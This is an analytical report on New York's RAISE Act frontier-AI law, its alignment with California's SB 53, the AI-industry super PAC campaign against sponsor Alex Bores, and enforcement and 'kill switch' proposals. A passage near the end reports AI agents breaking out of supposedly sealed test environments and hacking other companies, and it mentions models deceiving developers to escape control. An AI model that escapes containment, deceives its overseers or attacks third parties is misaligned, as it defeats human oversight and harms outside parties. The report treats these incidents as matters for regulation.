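Between 8 and 16 December, traders in Neyman's market learned both that Hochul might veto the bill and that her rewrite might not count, and the price fell by 37 points. In the second market, which had no rule about rewrites, the price had fallen by 31 points by the 15th. The difference suggests that Neyman's ruling accounted for only about six points of the fall, but this estimate is rough because both markets were small.

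According to Manifold's automatic summary of Neyman's ruling, a copy of SB 53 would resolve the market to "not approved by the legislature". Traders put that outcome at 0.7% on 6 December and 0.9% ten days later, while the chance that the bill would pass the legislature without becoming law rose from 29% to 57%. Anyone who expected the ruling to decide the market should have bought the first outcome, but traders bought the second, which would pay out after a veto. However, Neyman himself wrote only that the market would resolve "NO", so some traders may have understood the ruling differently.

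One trader lowered the second market's price because the year was running out, but that can't explain the fall either. The comments on both pages run from newest to oldest. Their order suggests that he did this before 6 December, and the price was at 80% after that.

City & State reported that legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of SB 53, which also makes a veto the more natural explanation. Traders who believed the report would have thought it unlikely that Hochul would sign with such a copy agreed, as in Neyman's ruling. If she refused to compromise, a veto was more likely.

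### Did New York get a stricter law that diverged from California's?

The trade groups that warned of a patchwork gave no probabilities to score. Whether the patchwork they described came about depends on which test is used.

| Test | June bill | Exact copy of SB 53 | Amended law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Hochul sign a bill? | Yes | Would have passed this test | Yes |
| Does the text differ from SB 53? | Almost entirely | No | In a few places, mostly stricter |
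| Must a company that already follows SB 53 behave differently in New York? | Yes, possibly including which models it releases | Hardly | Yes, in its reporting, filings and fees |

Hochul's signature alone doesn't show whether the two states diverged, because she would have had to sign an exact copy of SB 53 too.

The law Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 was still the June bill until she signed an amendment on 27 March 2026. The June bill was much stricter than SB 53 in several respects, so a forecast that New York would enact a stricter, divergent law by the end of 2025 could be counted as literally correct. Nobody involved expected that text to last. Gounardes's communications director, Billy Richling, told San Francisco Public Press that if the amendment wasn't done by 19 March, when the June bill would take effect, "the entire New York State legislative apparatus" would not be doing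 its job. The legislature passed the amendment in time, but Hochul signed it eight days after the deadline.

People who compared the amended law with SB 53 disagreed about how much the remaining differences matter. San Francisco Public Press called the two laws "nearly indistinguishable in their regulatory effect", while Phillips-Robins and Singer found "minor but meaningful" differences.

The third test is the most useful for a company. According to Morrison Foerster, the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. A large developer could therefore probably publish one set of documents for both states, if they were detailed enough for New York. It would still need to report incidents within 72 hours, file a disclosure statement with the new office, and pay a share of the office's costs. It would not have to test its models differently or hold back a model that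 California allowed it to release.

A company could also apply New York's 72-hour deadline everywhere and use one procedure for judging incidents, though it would still have to report to each state. New York's main additional requirements would then be the filing and the fee. Phillips-Robins and Singer concluded in February that developers were not yet facing the "substantial additional compliance burden" that supporters of federal preemption had anticipated. Their judgment is partly a forecast, because New York's duties don't begin until January 2027 and the new office can add reporting requirements.

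The amended law is therefore somewhat stricter than SB 53 on most points where the two differ, but it is much harder to justify calling it divergent. The June bill could have made a model that was legal in California illegal in New York, and the amended law has no rule that would do that.

### Rival descriptions of the outcome

People who followed the negotiations were often discussing different texts or comparing them with different things, so their descriptions of the result seem incompatible.

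| Who | Description | Text described | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bores | "The strongest AI transparency law in the country" | Deal of 19 December | Other states' laws |
| Tech:NYC | Aligned "largely with California's AI law" | Deal of 19 December | A patchwork of state rules |
| Anonymous source quoted by Lapowsky | Little difference between signing it and a veto | Governor's rewrite | No New York law at all |

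Bores made his claim in the announcement from Governor Kathy Hochul's office. It is more modest than it sounds, since California was the only other state with a law of this kind. It also covers only transparency, and the deal had dropped the ban on deployment, the June bill's strongest rule that was not about transparency. New York's reporting rules do go further than California's in most respects. But California's whistleblower protections also help information reach the state, and New York's law has no equivalent.

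In the New York State Senate's announcement, the sponsors list as an improvement that the law "expands access to critical safety incident reports". This cannot mean public access, because the Senate's text of the amended law exempts those reports from public-records requests, although it lets the new office share them with other government bodies.

Tech:NYC's description is compatible with Bores's, because a law can follow California's on most points and be stricter on the rest. Each side emphasized the part it had wanted. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called the combination of the two states' laws "a big step in the right direction" in a statement to the New York Times that IAPP quoted. The law regulates OpenAI, so the company's support suggests that it did not expect the remaining differences to burden it much.

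The anonymous remark is the harshest of the three, but the source made it before the deal, when Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, was also calling Hochul's rewrite a "gutting" of the bill. The remark is somewhat exaggerated as a judgment of the rewrite, because New York's own power to enforce the rules would matter if California enforced its law weakly or repealed it. It fits the final deal much less well, because the sponsors also won a shorter deadline and an office that can write new rules.

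Bores told City & State that the deal proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The signed text does go further than SB 53, but only slightly. Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country on the day of the signing, but was more restrained in January. He told San Francisco Public Press that he was happy with the outcome, but that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach and he might try to change that in future.

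## What happened to the sponsor whom the AI industry's super PAC targeted?

Alex Bores ran for Congress in 2026 and lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly. Leading the Future, the super PAC that had promised to stop Bores, spent about $8 million against him. But groups that favor stricter AI rules spent more than twice as much to help him, and Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. It is hard to say how much the super PAC's spending contributed to Bores's defeat.

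### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives. Its model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose former spokesman Josh Vlasto now co-leads the AI group. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes the method as raising a very large sum, using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and spreading money among allies in both parties.

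The main committee passes money to Think Big, which spends on Democrats, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans. A related nonprofit, Build American AI, can run issue ads without disclosing its donors. According to HR NEWS, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million between them. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million in 2025. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million. Many press accounts call the network OpenAI's side of the fight, although the donors they name are Brockman and his wife, not the company.

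On 17 November 2025, the group named Bores as its first target. Its leaders accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country in AI, according to Newsio's copy of a CNBC report, *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025). Bores replied that people who feared regulation by someone who understood their business were "telling on themselves", Common Dreams reported.

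The group first spoke of spending "millions". Three weeks later it raised the figure to at least $10 million, Bores (2026) wrote in The Nation. The increase came just before the June bill reached Hochul, but it is uncertain whether the threat influenced her.

New York's 12th district was an odd place for the super PAC to start, because any Democrat who won there would probably support AI regulation. The district covers midtown and upper Manhattan, where Democrats outnumber Republicans seven to one, and several of the super PAC's donors also gave heavily to Donald Trump. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Adam Kovacevich, the founder of Chamber of Progress, as saying that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians", in this case that anyone who leads a push for AI rules without the industry's input will become a target.

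### What the advertisements said

The first advertisement, in December 2025, attacked the RAISE Act for "creating a chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", as Lapowsky quoted it.

In 2026 the group turned to Bores's former job at Palantir. He says he left the company during Trump's first term because of its work on immigration enforcement, but the connection was awkward for a Democrat in Manhattan. By February, Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supported him, was running ads defending him on this point, according to Political Bytes' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* (2026).

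A supporter complained in *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the attack ads avoided mentioning AI because the super PAC's position on it was so unpopular. That explanation fits the ads about Palantir but not the December ad. The post also said that Palantir sponsored the super PAC, but the known donor is Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, rather than the company itself. It was still strange for his money to pay for attacks on Bores for having worked at Palantir.

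A third attack was that Bores was beholden to Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. In an Associated Press report that Newsday (2026) carried in mid-June, Vlasto said that Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to elect Bores. Other candidates repeated the charge. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, told Bores that he was in the middle of a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores answered that the race was "one ideology versus another".

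According to Newsday, Leading the Future opposed the June bill but accepted the modified version. It still went on attacking Bores for another six months. Since the group had already got most of what it wanted in Albany, this suggests that it mainly wanted to keep him out of Congress or to make an example of him.

### Who paid for the campaign to help him

The largest network supporting Bores was Public First, led by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. They set it up to counter Leading the Future. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic. Carson objected to the idea that the network was Anthropic's tool, and told the Associated Press that it had raised $30 million from other organizations before Anthropic gave. By his figures, Anthropic had supplied about 40 percent of the money at that point.

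Public First Action funded Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which draws on federal filings, shows that $19.45 million of the PAC's $20.74 million came from within the Public First network. The filings don't name the network's own donors, so they don't show how much of the money spent on Bores originally came from Anthropic.

Two smaller super PACs, Dream NYC and You Can Push Back, supported only the sponsor. Daniel Ziegler, a researcher at Anthropic, had given $290,000 of the $402,510 that Dream NYC raised by the end of March, according to Transformer. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, created You Can Push Back and pledged about $3.5 million. He said his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates".

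Larsen's group may not have been entirely open about its methods. Politico found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting in favor of Bores, and evidence suggesting they were connected to You Can Push Back. The group declined to comment, according to a Verge article copied in The Verge Today.

Bores also used the threat to raise money for his own campaign. In February he held a fundraiser in San Francisco, and his spokeswoman told City & State (2026) that he was seeking support from "ordinary Americans wherever he can get it to fight back". Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists donations to him by early June of $186,000 from Anthropic employees, $73,800 from Google employees and $57,500 from OpenAI employees, so not all of OpenAI's staff sided with Brockman.

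### How much each side spent

Published totals for this race differ by millions of dollars, largely because they were compiled on different dates and spending rose rapidly in June. As an election approaches, super PACs must report large expenditures to the Federal Election Commission within a day or two, and each report gives a running total. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) put its spending on Bores at $1.22 million in the 14 February filing and $6.47 million in the 10 June filing. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) of 10 June put that PAC's spending on him at $3.90 million. Transformer's tracker page *Think Big* (2026) gives the latest total against Bores, $8.16 million. The table also includes the spending that Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported in March.

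| Date in 2026 | Spent against Bores | Spent for Bores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | $1.22 million | Not reported there | Think Big |
| Early March | $1.95 million | $0.60 million | Transformer |
| 4 June | $4.17 million | $5.50 million | Transformer |
| 10 June | $6.47 million | $3.90 million by Jobs and Democracy PAC alone | Think Big; Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Mid-June | $7.6 million | Over $10 million | Newsday |
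| 1 December | $8.16 million | $15.03 million by Jobs and Democracy PAC alone | Transformer; Transformer |

Jobs and Democracy PAC reported nearly three quarters of its spending on Bores after 10 June, less than two weeks before the vote, so any total from 10 June or earlier is far too low.

The figures also differ because reporters counted different groups. After the result, West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026) put spending for Bores at $11 million, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put it at $13 million. Both counted only the Public First network. Rogelberg's $19 million covers all the super PACs supporting Bores and is about right. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15.03 million, Campaign Finance Dashboard, an unofficial site, lists $1.84 million for Dream NYC, and You Can Push Back had spent $1.90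 million by 4 June, for a total of $18.8 million. The true figure is somewhat higher if Larsen's group spent the rest of his pledge.

Leading the Future's reported spending fell short of its pledge. After his defeat, Bores said his opponents had spent over $10 million. He may have been repeating the pledge or counting advertisements missing from the filings.

Lasher had his own super PAC, Stand for New York, funded entirely by former mayor Michael Bloomberg, with no money from AI companies. Stand for New York PAC (2026) reported receiving $10 million and spending $8.73 million by 3 June. Nuestro PAC (2026) reported spending another $2.01 million by 11 June, which Campaign Finance Dashboard lists as opposing Lasher. With the AI money, the total comes to about $39 million, the figure that Gothamist's *Micah Lasher wins primary for high profile Manhattan congressional seat* took from federal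 records.

This was by far the biggest race of the year for both AI networks. Think Big put 43% of its spending on candidates into opposing Bores, and Jobs and Democracy PAC put 81% of its spending into supporting him. Think Big's next largest sum was $1.43 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, who lost.

### Lasher's victory

Bores lost to Lasher, 34% to 39.1%, according to the unofficial count in West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is “the Fight of Our Time”* (2026). Schlossberg came third with 10.8%.

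Almost the whole party establishment supported Lasher. He had worked for Bloomberg and for Nadler, who wanted Lasher to succeed him, and had been Hochul's director of policy when she first became governor. All three endorsed him, and Hochul came to his victory party. Bores had strong union backing, but it did not match Lasher's establishment support.

The two men held similar views on AI. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers. Before the vote, Carson called him "very good on AI issues too" and added, "We win either way." On the night of the vote, Lasher told the two AI companies that he would not be taking his "cues from either of you".

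Prediction markets had favored him since at least March, when no published poll showed him leading. A poll for Public First Action then showed Bores narrowly ahead, while polls for Leading the Future and for another candidate, the former Republican George Conway, showed Schlossberg leading.

| | Public First Action's poll, March | Leading the Future's poll, March | Result, 23 June |
|---|---|---|---|
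| Lasher | 19% | 6% | 39.1% |
| Bores | 20% | 11% | 34% |
| Schlossberg | 18% | 23% | 10.8% |
| Conway | 13% | 13% | 6.1% |

Traders may have given more weight to Lasher's endorsements than to early polls in which many voters recognized only a famous name. The race looked closer in May. Internal polls for Conway and for a super PAC supporting Bores had Bores slightly ahead, with many voters undecided, according to *AI spending reshapes race* (2026). The March and May polls all came from campaigns or groups with an interest in the numbers.

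### Did the money defeat Bores, or lift him?

Leading the Future set out to defeat Bores, and he lost by five points. But his allies say the super PAC's opposition helped him. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in single digits before the super PAC got involved, and that "the backlash" brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Moore (2026), in *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*, thought it unclear whether the attention helped or hurt him.

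Calvin's account is plausible, but the rise in the polls doesn't prove it. Candidates usually gain support as voters learn who they are, and Lasher gained more than Bores did. Between March and June, Bores rose 14 points from his level in Public First Action's poll, or 23 from his level in Leading the Future's. Lasher rose 20 or 33. No AI group was attacking Lasher, so a backlash against AI money can't explain his rise. Bloomberg's $10 million may have helped him.

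Bores's vote share combines several unknown effects, so the election result alone can't show whether the AI money helped or hurt him overall. Suppose he would have won 40% without any AI money, the advertisements for him added 4 points, and the attacks took away 10. He would end up with 34%, and he probably lost the nomination because of the attacks. If he would instead have won only 15%, the support and publicity added 22 points, and the attacks took away 3, he would still end up with 34%, but the AI money would have made him a contender.

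Leading the Future's advertisements may well have cost Bores votes. But Larsen says he joined the race because of the threat, and Public First exists to counter Leading the Future. If the super PAC had ignored Bores, much of the $19 million for him might never have arrived. The decision to target him could therefore have helped him overall, even if the advertisements themselves hurt him.

Results from more races would help measure the groups' influence, but only if the groups didn't choose races by their chances of winning. According to an article that Rep. Lieu's office posted in the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries. Public First Action had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. These records are weak evidence of influence because, as Kovacevich pointed out, such groups usually support incumbents, who nearly always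 win. A better test would be to show the advertisements in randomly chosen neighborhoods and compare the votes there with those in other neighborhoods.

### Did it make him famous or frighten other politicians?

The prediction that the attack would raise Bores's profile proved accurate. On the day Leading the Future named him as a target, the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, said the attacks would "bolster" his reputation as a champion of AI safety. He was then one of many state legislators with an AI bill, but by June he was at the center of the country's best-known AI contest, and donors who had never voted in New York were paying for his advertisements.

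The more important prediction was that his defeat would deter other politicians from regulating AI. Bores argued in The Nation that his race would show them whether anyone could put any check on AI, and the supporter on the Effective Altruism Forum feared that a loss would make them less likely to pass AI rules. If they were right, his loss is likely to have made legislators more cautious.

So far there is little sign that the campaign against Bores has deterred other politicians from supporting AI laws. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his State Senate race the same day Bores lost. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he campaigned openly against AI super PACs. He told Axios that his focus would not change. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign for Congress, and won in November. New York's legislature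 completed the RAISE Act deal in March, months after the threat, but that is poor evidence that lawmakers were undeterred, because the deal replaced the June bill with a weaker text that Leading the Future had accepted.

These examples leave out any legislators who decided not to introduce a bill because of a super PAC. They matter most for the question, but they have no reason to announce their decision. Fiefia and Rutinel are visible because they weren't deterred. A proper test would compare how many AI bills state legislators introduced before and after November 2025, how strict those bills were, and whether legislators planning to run for Congress became more cautious than the rest.

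The race also offers a mixed lesson for ambitious legislators. Bores lost, but the industry's opponents spent more than $2 supporting him for every dollar spent against him. Kovacevich thought Public First Action wanted to show politicians that they can count on support if they lead on AI regulation. Leading the Future has not repeated the attack on other Democrats. Transformer's tracker shows that Think Big had spent money on 17 candidates by 1 December and opposed only Bores.

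State legislators may still have reason to worry. By August, AI super PACs were also putting money into state elections, mostly in eight states including California, Texas and Florida, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

### After the primary

Leading the Future did not celebrate the result. When Axios asked about it, Vlasto said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took this as a sign that the group knew it had not caused the defeat. The group may equally have seen no advantage in boasting about beating a Democrat in a city where its donors were unpopular.

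Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the super PAC's main committee still had $31.5 million at the end of June, after giving $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission. But both AI networks largely stayed out of the close races in November. HR NEWS, citing The Intercept, reported that they spent a combined $50.7 million in the primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. In September, Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million, according to a New York Times report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

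Lasher won the general election on 3 November and will take his seat in January 2027. Democrats won back the House, and several Republicans whom American Mission had supported in close races lost. The most expensive loss was Senator Darline Graham's in South Carolina. American Mission and another committee linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million on her race, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

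Bores told Politico that alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry was "kryptonite for a campaign" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). That overstates the case, because Republicans lost all over the country, including many with no connection to the AI industry, and most of the safer candidates Leading the Future supported won.

The evidence is clearer that voters had started to care about AI. In the spring, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research. In November, 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decisions. The two questions aren't comparable, and data centers raise worries about electricity bills that have little to do with the RAISE Act. Still, a candidate with Bores's platform might well find voters more attentive next time.

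On 15 September, Bores and his former chief of staff, Anna Myers, launched a nonprofit called Who Decides. It had raised $10 million, more than Leading the Future had spent against him, and aims to raise another $20 million in 2027. Bores told Gioino (2026), in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, that he wants to work through local organizations in 11 battleground states to help groups Democrats already trust agree on a minimum AI agenda before the 2028 election. He also said that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary, and that 16 members of Congress had done so in the week after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic made headlines. All of them were Democrats. Leading the Future also intends to spend in the 2028 campaign.

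## Did New York stay aligned with California after the amendments?

New York's rules for frontier models stayed close to California's for the rest of 2026, but SB 53 did not become the ceiling on state law that one critic of Hochul's rewrite had feared. Illinois passed a similar law that also requires independent audits, and by September both Hochul and Newsom were discussing rules that would go further than either state had gone.

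### How New York is putting the law into effect

The amended law puts an office in the Department of Financial Services in charge. Early in 2026 Hochul named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. On 21 September she introduced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman. He had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. WRFA reported that other department staff were already working on the law and that DIGIT would hire more people in the following months.

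Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* put the state's budget for the work at $10.4 million, to pay for computer systems and staff. Large frontier developers have to cover the cost of administering the law. If eight of them split that sum equally, each would pay $1.3 million, more than the maximum penalty for a first violation. The actual bills could be quite different, because some of the money may be for one-time setup and the statute doesn't define the basis for the "pro rata shares" companies must pay.

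Companies could start registering on 10 November, when DIGIT's portal opened, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas cualquier* (2026). The department's deadline is 1 January 2027, according to the legal news site National Law Review, although several reports in September had said that companies would have to register in November.

The statute sets the main duties, and the department's guidance adds dates and procedures. The second column below comes from the New York State Senate's text of the amended law, and the third from accounts of the guidance in the National Law Review and Infobae.

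| | Statute | Department's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A large frontier developer needs a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York | Register by 1 January 2027 |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another schedule that DIGIT accepts | Within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours of determining, or having grounds to believe, that an incident has occurred | Same deadline, through a secure portal |
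| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Alert a suitable authority within 24 hours | The alert does not replace the 72-hour report |

DIGIT's guidance on urgent incidents settles an ambiguity in the statute. The statute makes the 72-hour duty "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which a company could read to mean that one call to the police is enough. A court would not have to accept DIGIT's view, but a company that sent only the urgent alert would be taking a pointless risk.

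If the first reporting quarter is January to March 2027, the first risk summaries are due by 30 April. The statute requires only a summary of "any assessment" of risks from a company's internal use of its own models, which is narrower than the quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk that news reports often describe. A company that carried out no assessment in a quarter could argue that it had nothing to send, unless it had committed to one in its safety framework.

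The statute requires incident reports to include only the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents to DIGIT, which must review the companies' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

On the day the portal opened, Hochul also launched a state AI testing center at Binghamton University. It is funded by a $30 million gift and $25 million from the state, according to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026). The center will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, according to the payments news site The Paypers. More than 80 scientists will contribute, using computing power from the Empire AI partnership.

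Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* pointed out that the center can study only what companies make public, which is a likely weakness. The amended law does not require companies to let the state test unreleased models. The center could check whether a released model behaves as its developer claims, but it would have to take the developer's word about unreleased ones.

### Who will enforce it?

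On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, or ASSET. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and other AI laws, draft policy proposals, and advise the office's other investigators, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) describes it as apparently the first state enforcement team to work only on AI. In late November, about five weeks before the law was due to take effect, James was still recruiting lawyers for the unit.

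The unit will depend partly on DIGIT for information. Under the June bill, companies would have reported incidents directly to the attorney general. Under the amended law, they report to DIGIT, which must consider forwarding the reports to her but doesn't have to. This arrangement could be awkward if a future governor and attorney general disagreed about AI, since DIGIT is part of the governor's administration.

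James can also get information directly from technology workers, through a portal her office publicized in September for reporting dangerous and possibly illegal AI development. But an employee who used it would have less protection than one in California, because the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

The consequences of refusing to register are less clear. After a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company in this category. The attorney general might also be able to seek up to $1 million, since she can act when a company fails to send the state a required document, and a disclosure statement is arguably one. A state spokesperson declined to tell reporters how New York would proceed.

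### Hochul's plans to go further

At the news conference on 21 September, Hochul said the state would look into an AI "kill switch", a way to shut down or isolate a model in an emergency. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, called the announcement "a significant about-face" for a governor who had watered down the June bill a year earlier. When reporters asked whether she regretted those changes, Hochul did not answer directly but said the law could be stronger and the legislature could act in its next session, according to World Journal's *霍楚推進AI安全法 擬研究「緊急關閉機制」*.

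"About-face" fairly describes the change in how strict Hochul wanted the law to be. But Newsom had also proposed a kill switch, so she was still following California, as she had in December. Her two positions are consistent if she mainly wanted to avoid getting far ahead of California.

On 24 November, after the election, she signed a ban on toys with AI chatbots and said AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). She may therefore have meant what she said in September, even though she was speaking six weeks before the election. However, a promise to discuss a topic is still far from a bill.

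A "kill switch" rule can require companies to be able to turn their models off, or it can let the government order a shutdown. A bill in Congress from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is of the first kind. It would require companies to keep the ability "to throttle, suspend, or fully shut down a covered AI system", Spangler reported. Letting the government order a shutdown would be much closer to the June bill's ban on deployment, because the state could overrule a company's judgment about its own model.

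New York would probably need a new statute for either rule. DIGIT can write rules to carry out the existing law and can ask for more reports, but the law doesn't mention shutdowns. DIGIT could perhaps make companies explain how they would turn a model off. Even under a strong shutdown rule, a company couldn't switch off copies of a model that run on other people's computers, whether it published the weights or someone stole them.

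Gounardes had made more definite proposals in two bills, both still in a Senate committee in September. One would require large frontier developers to have a yearly independent third-party review, similar to the audit that the legislature cut from the RAISE Act shortly before the vote in June 2025. The other would have the state set minimum standards for safety frameworks.

The minimum standards would probably change more. Under both the amended law and SB 53, a company decides how much risk is too much, and neither law penalizes it for setting the limit too high. An outside reviewer could confirm that a company had fully followed a weak framework. With minimum standards, the state could object to the framework itself, which would restore part of what New York lost when it dropped the deployment ban.

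Events over the summer gave both Hochul and Gounardes a stronger case. Spangler reported several cases in which AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. The amended law, like California's, probably would not make a developer report such an event. If nobody was hurt and the damage was well under $1 billion, it would have to be reported only if the model had deceived its developer to escape control. An agent that found and used a hole in the test environment might not have deceived anyone.

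### Did SB 53 become a ceiling?

The anonymous source who objected to Hochul's rewrite in December 2025 told Lapowsky that SB 53 was meant as a floor and would "suddenly become the ceiling". Within a year, this prediction proved wrong about other states. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has requirements similar to SB 53's and adds independent audits of whether companies comply with their safety duties.

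California also kept regulating AI after SB 53, passing a series of laws in 2026, and Newsom recommended more. Most AI laws have little to do with catastrophic risk, so the number of new ones is weak evidence that California is moving beyond SB 53. Newsom's kill switch proposal is better evidence, because it would add a duty that SB 53 lacks.

The prediction was more accurate for New York itself. In March, the amended law went slightly beyond SB 53, mainly in its reporting deadline, registration and fees. Since then New York has added a testing center and an enforcement unit, but the law's duties have not changed. Every proposal to make them stricter was still waiting for the 2027 session.

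It is also not entirely clear what Illinois disproves. The source was speaking before the incidents of summer 2026 and before executives at several AI companies called for the industry to slow down. Without those events, SB 53 might have remained the limit for several years. But nothing in Hochul's deal stopped a state from going further, so the copied text was only ever a political obstacle.

Crowell & Moring wrote that the laws of California, New York and Illinois together form a "de facto national standard" for safety and incident reporting, a phrase Gounardes and Bores had used in September 2025 to describe their hopes. The Paypers emphasized instead that the three states' requirements "are not uniform". Both descriptions are reasonable, because the rules differ but a company that operates in all three states can meet them with one set of practices by taking the strictest rule from each.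 It would report incidents within New York's 72 hours, pay for Illinois's audits, and give its staff California's whistleblower protections, which is more work than one law would require.

States could also share what they learn. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests doing this through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York's statute allows DIGIT to pass confidential reports to "other governmental entities" and doesn't limit these to agencies in New York. If DIGIT shared an ordinary incident report as soon as it arrived, California could learn of the incident up to 12 days before its own reporting deadline.

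### Trump's executive order and the threat of a lawsuit

Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine explained. It also set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge such laws. The order can't cancel a state law by itself. That requires a court ruling or an act of Congress that overrides the states.

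On the day Hochul signed the June bill, Bores said in her office's announcement that New York had "defeated" Trump's attempt to stop the RAISE Act through executive action. That was premature, because although Trump's order had not stopped Hochul from signing, a task force that sues over state laws could still act at any time.

Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, a guide by the law firm Wiley, called the amended law "another unique state standard", in tension with the administration's push for a single federal law. The White House had not softened its position by September 2026, when an official told Spangler that the most restrictive states "should not dictate national AI policy".

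MultiState had argued that matching laws in New York and California would be easier to defend against the complaint about a patchwork of state rules, but matching laws also share legal weaknesses. If a court decided that California could not force companies to publish safety frameworks, as NetChoice's First Amendment argument would suggest, New York's nearly identical requirement would be vulnerable too. New York's registration and fee requirements give a challenger more to attack. Under the amended law, if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force, so New York could lose the registration rule and keep the reporting duties.

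A week after the signing, Good Judgment Open's *Before 14 November 2026, will a New York state or US federal* (2025) asked whether a court would stop New York from enforcing any part of the RAISE Act. Even a temporary order, a judgment that a single provision was illegal, or a settlement that prevented enforcement would count as "yes". The question opened at 50% for each answer, but that was probably the site's default setting, so it would be wrong to score it as a forecast.

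By late November, the RAISE Act had very probably not been blocked by a court or overridden by Congress. Crowell & Moring still described the law as taking effect on 1 January, and the National Law Review was telling companies to prepare for its registration, publication and reporting duties. Their advice would presumably have been different if a court had blocked any of these duties. Crowell & Moring also wrote that the new majorities in Congress were promising federal AI legislation, which suggests that Congress had not yet overridden the state laws. These sources are weaker evidence about whether anyone had sued, because a suit that no judge has ruled on doesn't change what companies have to do.

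Even a certain "no" would be weak evidence of how the law will fare in court, because the question closed seven weeks before the amended law's duties were due to begin. A company can sometimes challenge a law before it takes effect, but in 2026 no company faced a deadline or a fine under the new text, and judges are reluctant to issue urgent orders against a harm that is months away. Companies have much more reason to sue in 2027, when they must publish their frameworks and the attorney general can start seeking penalties.
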